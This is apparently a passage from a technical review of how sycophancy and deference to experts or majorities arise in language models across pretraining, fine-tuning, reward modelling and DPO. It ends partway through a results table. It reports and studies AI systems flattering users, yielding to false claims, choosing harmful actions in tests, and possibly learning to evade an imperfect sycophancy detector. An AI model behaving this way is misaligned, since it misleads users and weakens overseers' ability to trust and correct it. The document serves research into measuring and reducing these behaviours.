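Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is its average over the correcting ones. This shifts the log-odds by $\ln(m_1/m_0)$. A shift of 2 would take a model from 50% agreement to 88%, but a model that started at 1% would only reach 7%. This is why Shapira and colleagues expect little amplification on questions where the starting model has high confidence in the correct answer whatever the user thinks.

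When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is approximately $1 + \beta r$, so sycophancy grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting answers. The difference between the two averages is the mean reward gap.

The gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes only from the labels on comparisons between the two. For each such comparison, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and then average these values. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, this average equals the gap.

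Winning most of the comparisons is not enough to make the gap positive. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers are polished and beat any correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% are crude and win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 56% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are

$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times (-3.89) \approx -0.10$$

so their average reward is slightly lower than that of the corrections. Very weak training would make the model a little less sycophantic. At β = 1, however, training has largely discarded the crude answers and favours the polished ones, and a model that started at 50% agreement ends at 65%. At β = 5 it ends at 98%. The mean gap can therefore point in the wrong direction even at moderate strength, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the trend in either direction.

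If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters only approximately, the gap is certain to be positive only if the average log-odds exceed a margin that depends on the error. For example, if all the true and fitted win rates for these pairs are between 10% and 90% and the fit is off by 3 percentage points on average, the margin is 0.33, which corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. Many of the leanings researchers have measured in real preference data are smaller than this.

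Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might prefer agreement with a false claim because it seems kinder or because they believe the claim themselves. The second reason would matter for consensus preference, because raters are most likely to share the most widespread misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers. The large advantage for agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, though that dataset differs from the others in several ways.

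### Picking the best of several answers

A reward model can also influence answers without any training. In best-of-N selection, a developer draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that the share of answers with feature $g$ changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\ U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question.

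Best-of-N selection depends only on how the reward ranks the answers, so the size of the lead makes no difference. If A and B are equally likely at the start, the selected answer is A unless all N draws are B, which gives A a share of $1 - 0.5^N$. For N = 5 that is 97%, whether 51% or 99% of raters preferred A. Best-of-N can therefore exaggerate a tiny bias more than training at β = 5 would. When long answers differ in many ways, though, a tiny bonus for one feature will often not change their ranking.

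### A penalty for agreement

To stop training from making a model more sycophantic, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that works is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Because training multiplies rewards by β, the penalty cancels the log-odds shift $\ln(m_1/m_0)$ exactly. If the shift is negative, the penalty is zero because there is nothing to correct. Of all models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the model ordinary training would have produced.

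Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but didn't test it. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar signal and reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. In practice, agreement is hard to detect reliably because an answer can support a claim through its framing alone, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to evade it. The developer must also know which user claims are false, and could often use that knowledge to reward correct answers directly. The penalty only restores the starting level of sycophancy, so any from pretraining or SFT remains.

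### Testing the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or responds to the model with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

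They then applied best-of-N selection to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive reward gap and fell on the others. Part of this result is almost guaranteed, because best-of-N selection picks the answer that the reward model scores highest. But the researchers had measured the gap on answers from other models, so the experiment also shows that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's. The tested model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

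The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the trend. The instruction to support the user probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and reward models give lower scores to hedged answers and higher scores to confident ones. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this. Some of the questions are also poor tests, including one in which the user suggests that the model's favourite colour is blue. The reward models are also old. One is a DeBERTa model, a type that favoured answers agreeing with wrong users more often than newer models did in Fein and colleagues' tests.

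### Sycophancy from neutral data

Preference training can also increase sycophancy by means other than the reward gap. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) reports a large increase in sycophancy in a model whose preference data mostly penalised agreement with false claims.

The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Each model answered 1,000 MMLU questions that all 49 models in the study got right. A user then challenged the answer in one of 11 ways, and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. Most challenges are simple pushback, such as "Are you sure?", but others cite an expert, a textbook, research or what most people think. The average therefore mainly measures sycophancy, but it also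 reflects some deference to authority and consensus.

The model switched 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO, and 33% after a final stage with verifiable rewards.

DPO uses the exponential reweighting formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's score.

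About half of Olmo 3's pairs came from a method called delta learning, in which no person or model compares the two answers. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every winner, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every loser. If $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the winners' and losers' authors give to a text, the score that best explains such labels is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

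Training therefore favours anything the large model is more likely to write than the small one, whether or not people prefer it. Qwen3-32B switched answers under pressure 13.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Qwen3-0.6B.

To test whether this difference passed to the new model, Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on delta-learning prompts with answers from different pairs of models. With the original pair, the trained model switched about 35% of the time according to the paper's text, or 38.1% according to its results table. When they reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers were marked as preferred, it switched 0.6% of the time. The prompts, answers, architecture and pretraining were the same in both runs, so the labels must have caused the difference.

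Across 15 such models, the log ratio of the two authors' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. But larger authors are often more capable and more sycophantic, so the correlation may partly reflect size. For six of the pairs, Blank and colleagues trained towards each author's answers in turn. In four pairs, the larger author is also the more sycophantic, and training towards its answers gave the higher rate. The table shows one of these four, followed by the two pairs in which the smaller author is the more sycophantic. The starting model's rate was 12.5%.

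| Author of winners (its rate) | Author of losers (its rate) | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The Olmo 2 pair supports the explanation that sycophancy itself passes to the new model, since the smaller model is the more sycophantic one and training towards its answers raised the rate. The pair of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B is evidence against it. The larger model is very slightly less sycophantic than the smaller one, yet training towards its answers doubled sycophancy, while training towards the smaller model's answers halved it. Something else that comes with size, perhaps a more accommodating style,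 seems to contribute.

For the other half of Olmo 3's data, a language model picked the winning answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. Training on that half alone raised the rate to only 21%. In Tülu 3, another open model, the original DPO data came entirely from such a pool, and DPO lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in that data with delta-learning pairs, the rate rose to 27%. Preference training therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy, and some comparisons of other models' checkpoints also find little effect.

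### Contrast and the failure of filtering

Training on the contrast between winners and losers had a stronger effect than copying the winners. SFT on the winning answers alone raised the rate to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that use both good and bad examples (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) raised it to between 32% and 45%. The highest figure is doubtful, because about half of that model's replies contained no readable answer. Still, the pattern fits the formula for DPO's reward, which depends on how the two authors differ rather than on what the winner's author does.

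Blank and colleagues then looked for the training examples responsible. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of these showed sycophancy. A language model also graded every pair for agreement with the user's views. When one answer endorsed a user's claim and the other rejected it, the endorsement won 10.6% of the time if the claim was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

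Shapira and colleagues' reasoning implies that labels like these should have reduced sycophancy, but their theory assumes a reward fitted separately to each prompt, with unlimited comparisons. In real training, what a network learns from one kind of prompt affects its behaviour on others. Olmo 3's data contained almost no examples of users disputing a correct answer, so its behaviour in that situation must have come from generalisation. The reversed labels support this conclusion, since they changed the rate so much without adding any such examples.

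Filtering the data also failed. One method compared the change in the network's internal activity during DPO with the difference between the winner and loser in each pair. Removing the 60,000 best-matching pairs barely affected sycophancy, although the same method had worked on a different problem behaviour. Another method selected the 25,000 pairs that seemed most likely to teach yielding to pressure. Training on them gave at most 3 percentage points more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs.

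One reason is that the data contained far more pairs than needed. With random delta-learning pairs, the rate was 14% after 10,000 examples, 27% after 50,000 and 31% after 75,000, almost the level of the full DPO model. A developer could therefore discard over 70% of the dataset and still have the problem. Blank and colleagues instead recommend changing which models write the responses, either by choosing models that are similarly sycophantic or by drawing on a large pool of models.

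The increase depends heavily on the wording of the challenge. All the figures above come from challenges that didn't name another answer. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model switched 97.5% of the time after SFT, 96.7% after DPO and 94.5% after the final stage. Even the model trained on reversed labels switched 82% of the time. Following a named wrong answer is closer to what studies of expert endorsements measure, and here the rate was already near its maximum before DPO. The cause of Olmo 3's compliance with such suggestions was therefore present before preference training.

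### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Developers often combine several rewards, and changing the weights alone can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose one reward scores an answer that corrects the user 1 point above one that agrees, while another, based on user feedback, scores the agreeing answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 on the first reward and 0.2 on the second, the correction leads by 0.4 points. A model that initially gives each answer half the time will, after training at β = 5, agree 12% of the time. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeing answer leads by 0.2 points, and the same training makes the model agree 73% of the time.

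Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

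Small trials before release showed that users liked the update, but the trials shared some of the new reward's weakness because they measured users' approval, as the thumbs ratings did. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

This case makes the reward explanation more plausible but can't prove it. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no sycophancy measurements or comparison of versions with and without the new reward. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so the improvement afterwards doesn't show which one caused the problem. New standing instructions had already reduced much of the harm before the withdrawal, so training was not the only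 influence on the behaviour. The case also concerns only users' approval, not how GPT-4o treated experts or majorities.

### Whether verifiable rewards avoid the problem

A program that checks answers gives no extra reward for mentioning a title or a poll. If it gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer against an incorrect one by $e^\beta$. Two correct answers earn the same reward, so their odds against each other don't change. A model that tends to cite professors would therefore keep citing them in its correct answers. Shapira and colleagues add that a check can be badly specified, in which case the bias comes from the specification rather than from people's preferences.

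Correctness rewards can also teach deference if the training prompts contain suggestions from a source. Suppose a professor names one of four options and is right 80% of the time, and the model has no knowledge of its own. Choosing the professor's option earns 0.8 points on average, and choosing any other earns 0.067. Training raises the log-odds of the professor's option by β times the difference, or 0.73β. The shift is zero for a source that guesses at random and negative for one that does worse than chance. Correctness rewards therefore move the model toward a source's suggestions only if the source beats chance, whereas a reward for following every hint does so regardless of accuracy.

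The size of the shift can still be wrong. Calibrated deference to this professor requires a shift of 2.48, which training produces only when β is about 3.4. At β = 10 the shift is 7.3, which would be calibrated for a professor who is right 99.8% of the time. Always choosing the likelier option scores the most points, but a judge trained this way would be overconfident in the professor if its probabilities were read as its confidence.

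Most mathematics and programming tasks contain no such suggestions, so training on them may leave existing deference largely unchanged. The checkpoints that Blank and colleagues tested are consistent with this. The stage with verifiable rewards changed Olmo 3's switching rate from 31.6% to 33.0% and Tülu 3's from 7.0% to 5.3%. These changes are small compared with the effect of different preference pairs.

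Reasoning models usually receive a lot of training with verifiable rewards, but the evidence from them is also mixed. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* found that they resisted false majority claims better than non-reasoning models on factual questions, but that DeepSeek-R1 resisted them less well than DeepSeek-V3 on human-preference data. Training on checkable problems might teach a model to verify facts without teaching it to resist a majority on matters of judgement. However, R1 and V3 differ in more than their rewards, since only R1 reasons at length before giving its verdict.

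## What reward models and assistants inherit from pretraining

The assistant and the reward model both start as pretrained networks, so a leaning from pretraining can enter through either one. Training adds β times the difference between two answers' scores to the assistant's starting log-odds of choosing one over the other. Suppose the starting model gives an answer that quotes a professor 60% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 0.2 points higher than the alternative because of an inherited leaning. After training at β = 5, the assistant gives that answer 80% of the time, even though no label favoured it.

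### Learning deference from prediction alone

In pretraining, a model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If token $i$ follows a certain context in a share $p_i$ of cases and the model gives it probability $q_i$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

This is lowest when $q_i = p_i$ for every token. The best predictor therefore reproduces how often writers continue a text in each way, whether or not the writers are right.

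Writers tend to quote experts they agree with, so text may show experts being believed more often than they are right. Suppose professors are right on 80% of four-option questions of some type, but texts accept the professor's answer 95% of the time. Calibrated deference would raise the log-odds of the professor's answer by 2.48 from a 25% baseline, while a perfect predictor of these texts would raise them by 4.04. The excess of 1.56 is authority preference, and it can arise without any reward training. Prediction can also favor familiar claims. If nine in ten pages repeat a myth, the best prediction for the next page gives the myth a probability of 90%.

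Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the effect of repetition by training small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models preferred neither. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models assigned the wrong solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they did so in 90%.

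Random errors had less influence. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 36%, and the wrong solutions split the rest. The model can learn a consistent rule, right or wrong, but it can't predict random mistakes. As in Condorcet's argument, independent errors do limited harm, while many copies of one error look like agreement. The experiment tested only the effect of how often a view appears in the training text, so it is evidence about familiarity, not about majorities stated in a prompt.

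A model can also learn to favour certain sources through prediction. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 7B further on biographies of 1,000 invented people, with no reward or preference labels. Each person had biographies in two styles, which gave conflicting facts. On short test statements, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version 63.9% of the time, and a higher probability than the social media version 60.7% of the time. Scientific reports had a similar advantage. The preference for formal text remained when the test statements were written like a novel, so the model wasn't just matching styles.

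To find out how such preferences might arise, Li and colleagues invented two groups of newspapers that gave contradictory biographies of the same people. For some people, they added neutral biographies and varied how often these agreed with each group. For the rest, the data contained only one biography from each group. The model favoured neither group when the neutral biographies supported both equally, but when they supported one group more often, it came to favour that group's claims even about people who had no neutral biographies.

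In this experiment, a source gained authority by agreeing with other training text. That may be a sensible way to learn which sources to trust, since reliable newspapers tend to agree with other reliable texts, but a newspaper would also gain authority by repeating a common mistake.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, produced a related effect with labels that had no prior meaning. They trained a model on definitions linking made-up names to famous people, each marked with one of two random strings. Other training examples agreed with every definition marked with the first string and contradicted every definition marked with the second. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, without examples that could confirm or contradict them. The model learned more from the new definitions marked with the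 first string.

The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. It also appeared in models trained from scratch. When asked directly which person a made-up name stood for, the model did better on definitions marked with a completely new string than on those marked with the reliable string, a result that remains unexplained.

Both experiments concern what a model learns during training, whereas a professor's endorsement in a prompt comes after training. Learned trust in experts also doesn't easily explain the effect of the dog's endorsement in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, because few texts show dogs getting exam questions right. Pretraining could still be responsible if it teaches something more general, such as that an answer somebody has just named is likely to come up again.

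Finished models also don't always use the information they have about sources. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), every model failed more than 35% of the time when told to ignore untrustworthy sources, and most repeated the bad information almost every time. They did much better on another task that depended on source quality, so they could apparently tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Gemma models gave extra weight to a claim merely because it was repeated, and telling them to consider credibility and repetition only partly corrected this.

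### Love and freedom in ten reward models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues) compares ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 series. An earlier study by some of the same researchers used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

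The larger test used 54 versions of the question, half about the best or greatest thing and half about the worst. The scored words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to study values. Its "agency" words concern individual goals, such as success and ability, and its "communion" words concern relationships, such as love and family.

When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as they should if they reflect values. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) was 0.40 to 0.43. If ranks are normally distributed, a random result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The groups therefore overlap a lot,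 but their highest-scoring replies differ visibly. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama models.

The same split appears before reward training. The researchers looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns. Llama favoured agency and Gemma favoured communion in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, so preference training did not create the difference.

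Another comparison uses the reward formula behind DPO. If $p$ is the probability that Gemma gives a token and $q$ the probability that Llama gives it, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is proportional to $\log q - \log p$, plus a constant. Tokens that neither model would ever write can have huge differences on this scale, so the researchers weighted the difference by the average probability:

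$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Across 21 pairs of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. The result is therefore not a quirk of the smallest models. But Meta and Google had already post-trained these models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

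### How much preference data removes the difference

The ten public reward models differ in more than their starting networks, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and used the same preference pairs and settings for both. One set of runs used about 77,000 Skywork pairs, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a separate collection.

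On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Across the finished models, the number of training pairs affected the size of the gap, but their source made little difference. It took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap.

Two further comparisons suggest that 100,000 pairs won't always be enough. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. Its preference did not weaken during training on Skywork, and the gap between it and the other two models remained after more than 100,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues had trained two other reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, on more than 630,000 pairs, and these still differed strikingly. Their training included a regulariser, an extra term that preserves the starting network's ability to write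 text. It may have preserved the network's preferences too, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary training on that much data.

The gap's persistence makes sense because the Bradley-Terry loss corrects scores only where the training pairs contradict them. If few pairs compare freedom with love, the starting network's preference can survive training even on a large dataset. The same may be true of citations and named experts, in which case much of how a reward model scores them comes from pretraining. A small dataset aimed at an inherited preference can still change it. Zhang and colleagues changed a reward model's preference for bold text with a few hundred consistent pairs.

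The controlled runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might remove an inherited preference sooner. The runs were also limited to small models and single-word replies. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which near-optimal longer replies followed the same pattern, but they did not measure how the gap affects the judgement of a full answer.

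### A liking for words about authority

The ten reward models also scored words from a second dictionary, which groups words by moral themes such as authority ("respect", "obedience", "hierarchy"). When scoring answers to what the greatest thing is, Llama reward models ranked the authority words higher than Gemma models did. This difference does not by itself show an inherited respect for authority.

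But Llama reward models also ranked authority words higher as answers to what the *worst* thing is. A reward model that valued authority should have ranked them lower there. Llama models may score these words higher as one-word answers to any big question. Gemma models likewise ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both kinds of question. Of the five moral themes, only care showed the reversal between questions that a real difference in values should produce.

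Even a clear result would have been indirect evidence, because ranking the word "authority" highly is different from giving more weight to a physician's claim than to a student's. A model could rank "obedience" last and still accept every claim from a professor.

In the same study, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to check their measure, using 360 examples that answered questions about the greatest thing with one of ten authority words. The model then answered every held-out version of the question with one of those words. A small amount of SFT can therefore replace the pretrained ranking of authority words, at least for this type of question.

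### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* covers more kinds of bias and tests whether they depend on the base model or the finetuning data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky measured 32 cognitive biases, most with paired prompts. In the anchoring test, for example, the model chooses what share of a budget to spend, either with no other number in the prompt or after being asked whether it would spend more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no systematic shift.

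The researchers used two base models, the original 7-billion-parameter Olmo and T5 11B. Olmo's own instruction dataset for SFT is Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's is Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each base model separately on each dataset, a method they call cross-tuning. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the initial values of the trainable weights, producing 12 models.

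Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on the MMLU exam questions did. Averaging the bias scores over seeds recovered much of the original pattern, and the averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models at 0.49 for Olmo and 0.59 for T5.

To compare the influence of the base model and the instruction data, they treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and checked which grouping put similar models together. If $a$ is a model's average distance to others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the other group, its silhouette score is

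$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when the grouping is uninformative. Grouping by base model gave an average of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups.

The base model clearly mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models with the same base were on average 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, compared with 4% for models with the same instruction data. When the researchers used the scores for 6,000 separate scenarios instead of 32 averages, the gap between the groupings shrank, with 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data. Both were better than chance, so the instruction data also had some influence.

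They repeated the detailed comparison on six public models based on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which other groups had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations. Grouping by base model gave 0.096 and grouping by instruction data gave 0.014. This is useful support because these models were fully fine-tuned instead of trained with LoRA. But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so a particular split would come out best by chance one time in ten.

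None of the 32 biases is authority bias. The bandwagon effect, the tendency to adopt a view or action because others have, is the closest to consensus preference. The table compares it with belief bias, which here measures how much a conclusion's believability affects the judgement of a logically valid argument. Each cell shows the scores for the three seeds.

| Base model | Instruction data | Belief bias | Bandwagon effect |
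|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Tulu-2 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | 0.02, 0.27, −0.02 |
| Olmo | Flan | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.12, −0.01, 0.23 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 | −0.05, 0.05, 0.03 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.31 |

Belief bias was negative in every Olmo run and positive in every T5 run, whatever the instruction data, so it follows the base model. The bandwagon effect did not consistently follow either the base model or the instruction data. In three of the four combinations of the two, changing only the seed moved it from close to zero to above 0.2. The study's general conclusion that pretraining shapes these biases more than instruction data does may be right on average, but the results show no sign of this for the bandwagon effect, the only one of the biases that concerns majorities.

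### What else changes with the base model

Swapping base models changes the training text, the architecture, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and usually the length of training. The comparison of T5 with Olmo is an extreme case. T5 processes the prompt in one part of its network, where each position can use information from both sides, and generates the answer in another. Olmo has a single part, where each position can use only what came before it. T5 also learned mainly by filling gaps in text, while Olmo learned by continuing it. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap in belief bias.

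Llama 3 and Gemma 2 are both transformers that read in one direction, but they differ in many details, and the experiments by Christian and colleagues don't separate the effects of those details from the effects of the pretraining text. Llama 2 and Mistral have much more similar architectures, yet their fine-tuned versions still grouped by base model. That makes architecture a less likely explanation for the grouping, though six models provide only weak evidence.

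The two studies also don't settle how much reward design contributes. Itzhak and colleagues varied the SFT examples but not the preference data, so their result can't show that preference training matters less than pretraining. Christian and colleagues held the preference data fixed and varied the starting network, which shows that the network matters. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced existing reward models' bias toward jargon by training them on new pairs, so the data matter too. The sizes of these two effects can't be compared, because one study measured words about values and the other measured style.

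### Changing the training text

A cleaner test keeps the architecture fixed and changes only the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on about 550 billion tokens of text that differed only in its content about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

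The base models then answered questions in which an AI assistant chooses between an acceptable action and a harmful but useful one. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and the documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. On topics the invented documents had not targeted, the documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 40% to 6%. The documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the targeted questions and had no effect on the others.

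All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the harmful action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Post-training can therefore preserve or reverse a tendency from pretraining, and a measurement on the base model doesn't show which will happen.

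These results show that text alone can change how a model behaves, even after preference training, but not that text causes deference. The test covered sycophancy along with many other topics, including deception and power-seeking, and the headline rates combine them all. The documents were also about AI systems, so the model may have learned how an AI is supposed to act. It would have to learn how far to trust a physician from other kinds of text.

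Such experiments are expensive, since each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit more cheaply by adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training. This stage, called mid-training, usually includes more carefully chosen text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited Olmo 3's mid-training data and retrained the model on 10 billion tokens instead of the usual 100 billion. The word "Okay" opened 83% of the artificial reasoning examples and had become a cue that made the model reason. The researchers replaced the word in those examples, but "Okay" still improved accuracy, as it had before mid-training. Late edits to the text may likewise fail to remove deference that a model learned early.

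A large rise in sycophancy in Olmo 3 also coincided with a change in training data. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave models short moral stories, each with a verdict that the model had supposedly just reached. A user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. At the end of the first pretraining stage, disagreement raised the rate of changed verdicts in Olmo 3 7B by 24 percentage points. Two thousand steps into mid-training, after text containing instructions had been added to the data, it raised the rate by 59 points.

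Huang and Cai do not claim that the instructions were the cause, since other parts of the training changed at the same time. Another open model, Apertus v1 8B, had instruction-style sources in its pretraining text and yielded little until SFT. Repeating Olmo 3's mid-training without the instructions could settle the matter, but no published study seems to have done that. No published study seems to have varied how often the experts in a pretraining corpus are right and then measured the model's deference to a named expert, either.

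*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and SFT, with preference training in a secondary role. That could be true on average and still be misleading about when a particular model gives in to a user. In one of Huang and Cai's stories, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Two models built on Llama 3.1 8B judged this story. When a user disagreed with their verdict, the probability of a changed verdict rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, and from 49% to 60% in Meta's own instruction-tuned model.

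Huang and Cai used 240 such stories to test how well earlier checkpoints predict which verdicts a finished model will abandon under pressure. They first predicted these verdicts from the finished model's behaviour without pressure, then measured how much of the remaining error each checkpoint removed. For six finished models, the base model removed at most 15% of this error, while the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85 to 98%. The base model predicted better for five versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without SFT or DPO. For these, it removed 33 to 94% of the error on a similar measure that also included other kinds of pressure.

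## Where in training the bias appears

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether base models already side with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large base models tended to agree with an opinion the user had stated, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither strengthened nor weakened this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and training on instructions made it stronger. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) then gave one of Perez and colleagues' tests to OpenAI's base models, which showed little or no sign of the tendency. Of OpenAI's models, only the later instruction-tuned ones clearly agreed with users.

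These results can all be right, because they concern different models. To find which stage introduces a bias, researchers need checkpoints from a single model's training, and several developers of open models now release them. If preference training creates the bias, the bias should be weak after SFT and strong after preference training.

### Three models and three kinds of agreement

*Don't Blame The Preferences* tests this on SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B with three sycophancy benchmarks. SycEval challenges the model's correct answers to mathematics and medical questions. Its rebuttals escalate from plain disagreement to an appeal to credibility, an argument and a citation, and the score is how often the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one. In the opinion test from Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the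 model supports. ELEPHANT presents moral dilemmas and requests for advice, and scores whether the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
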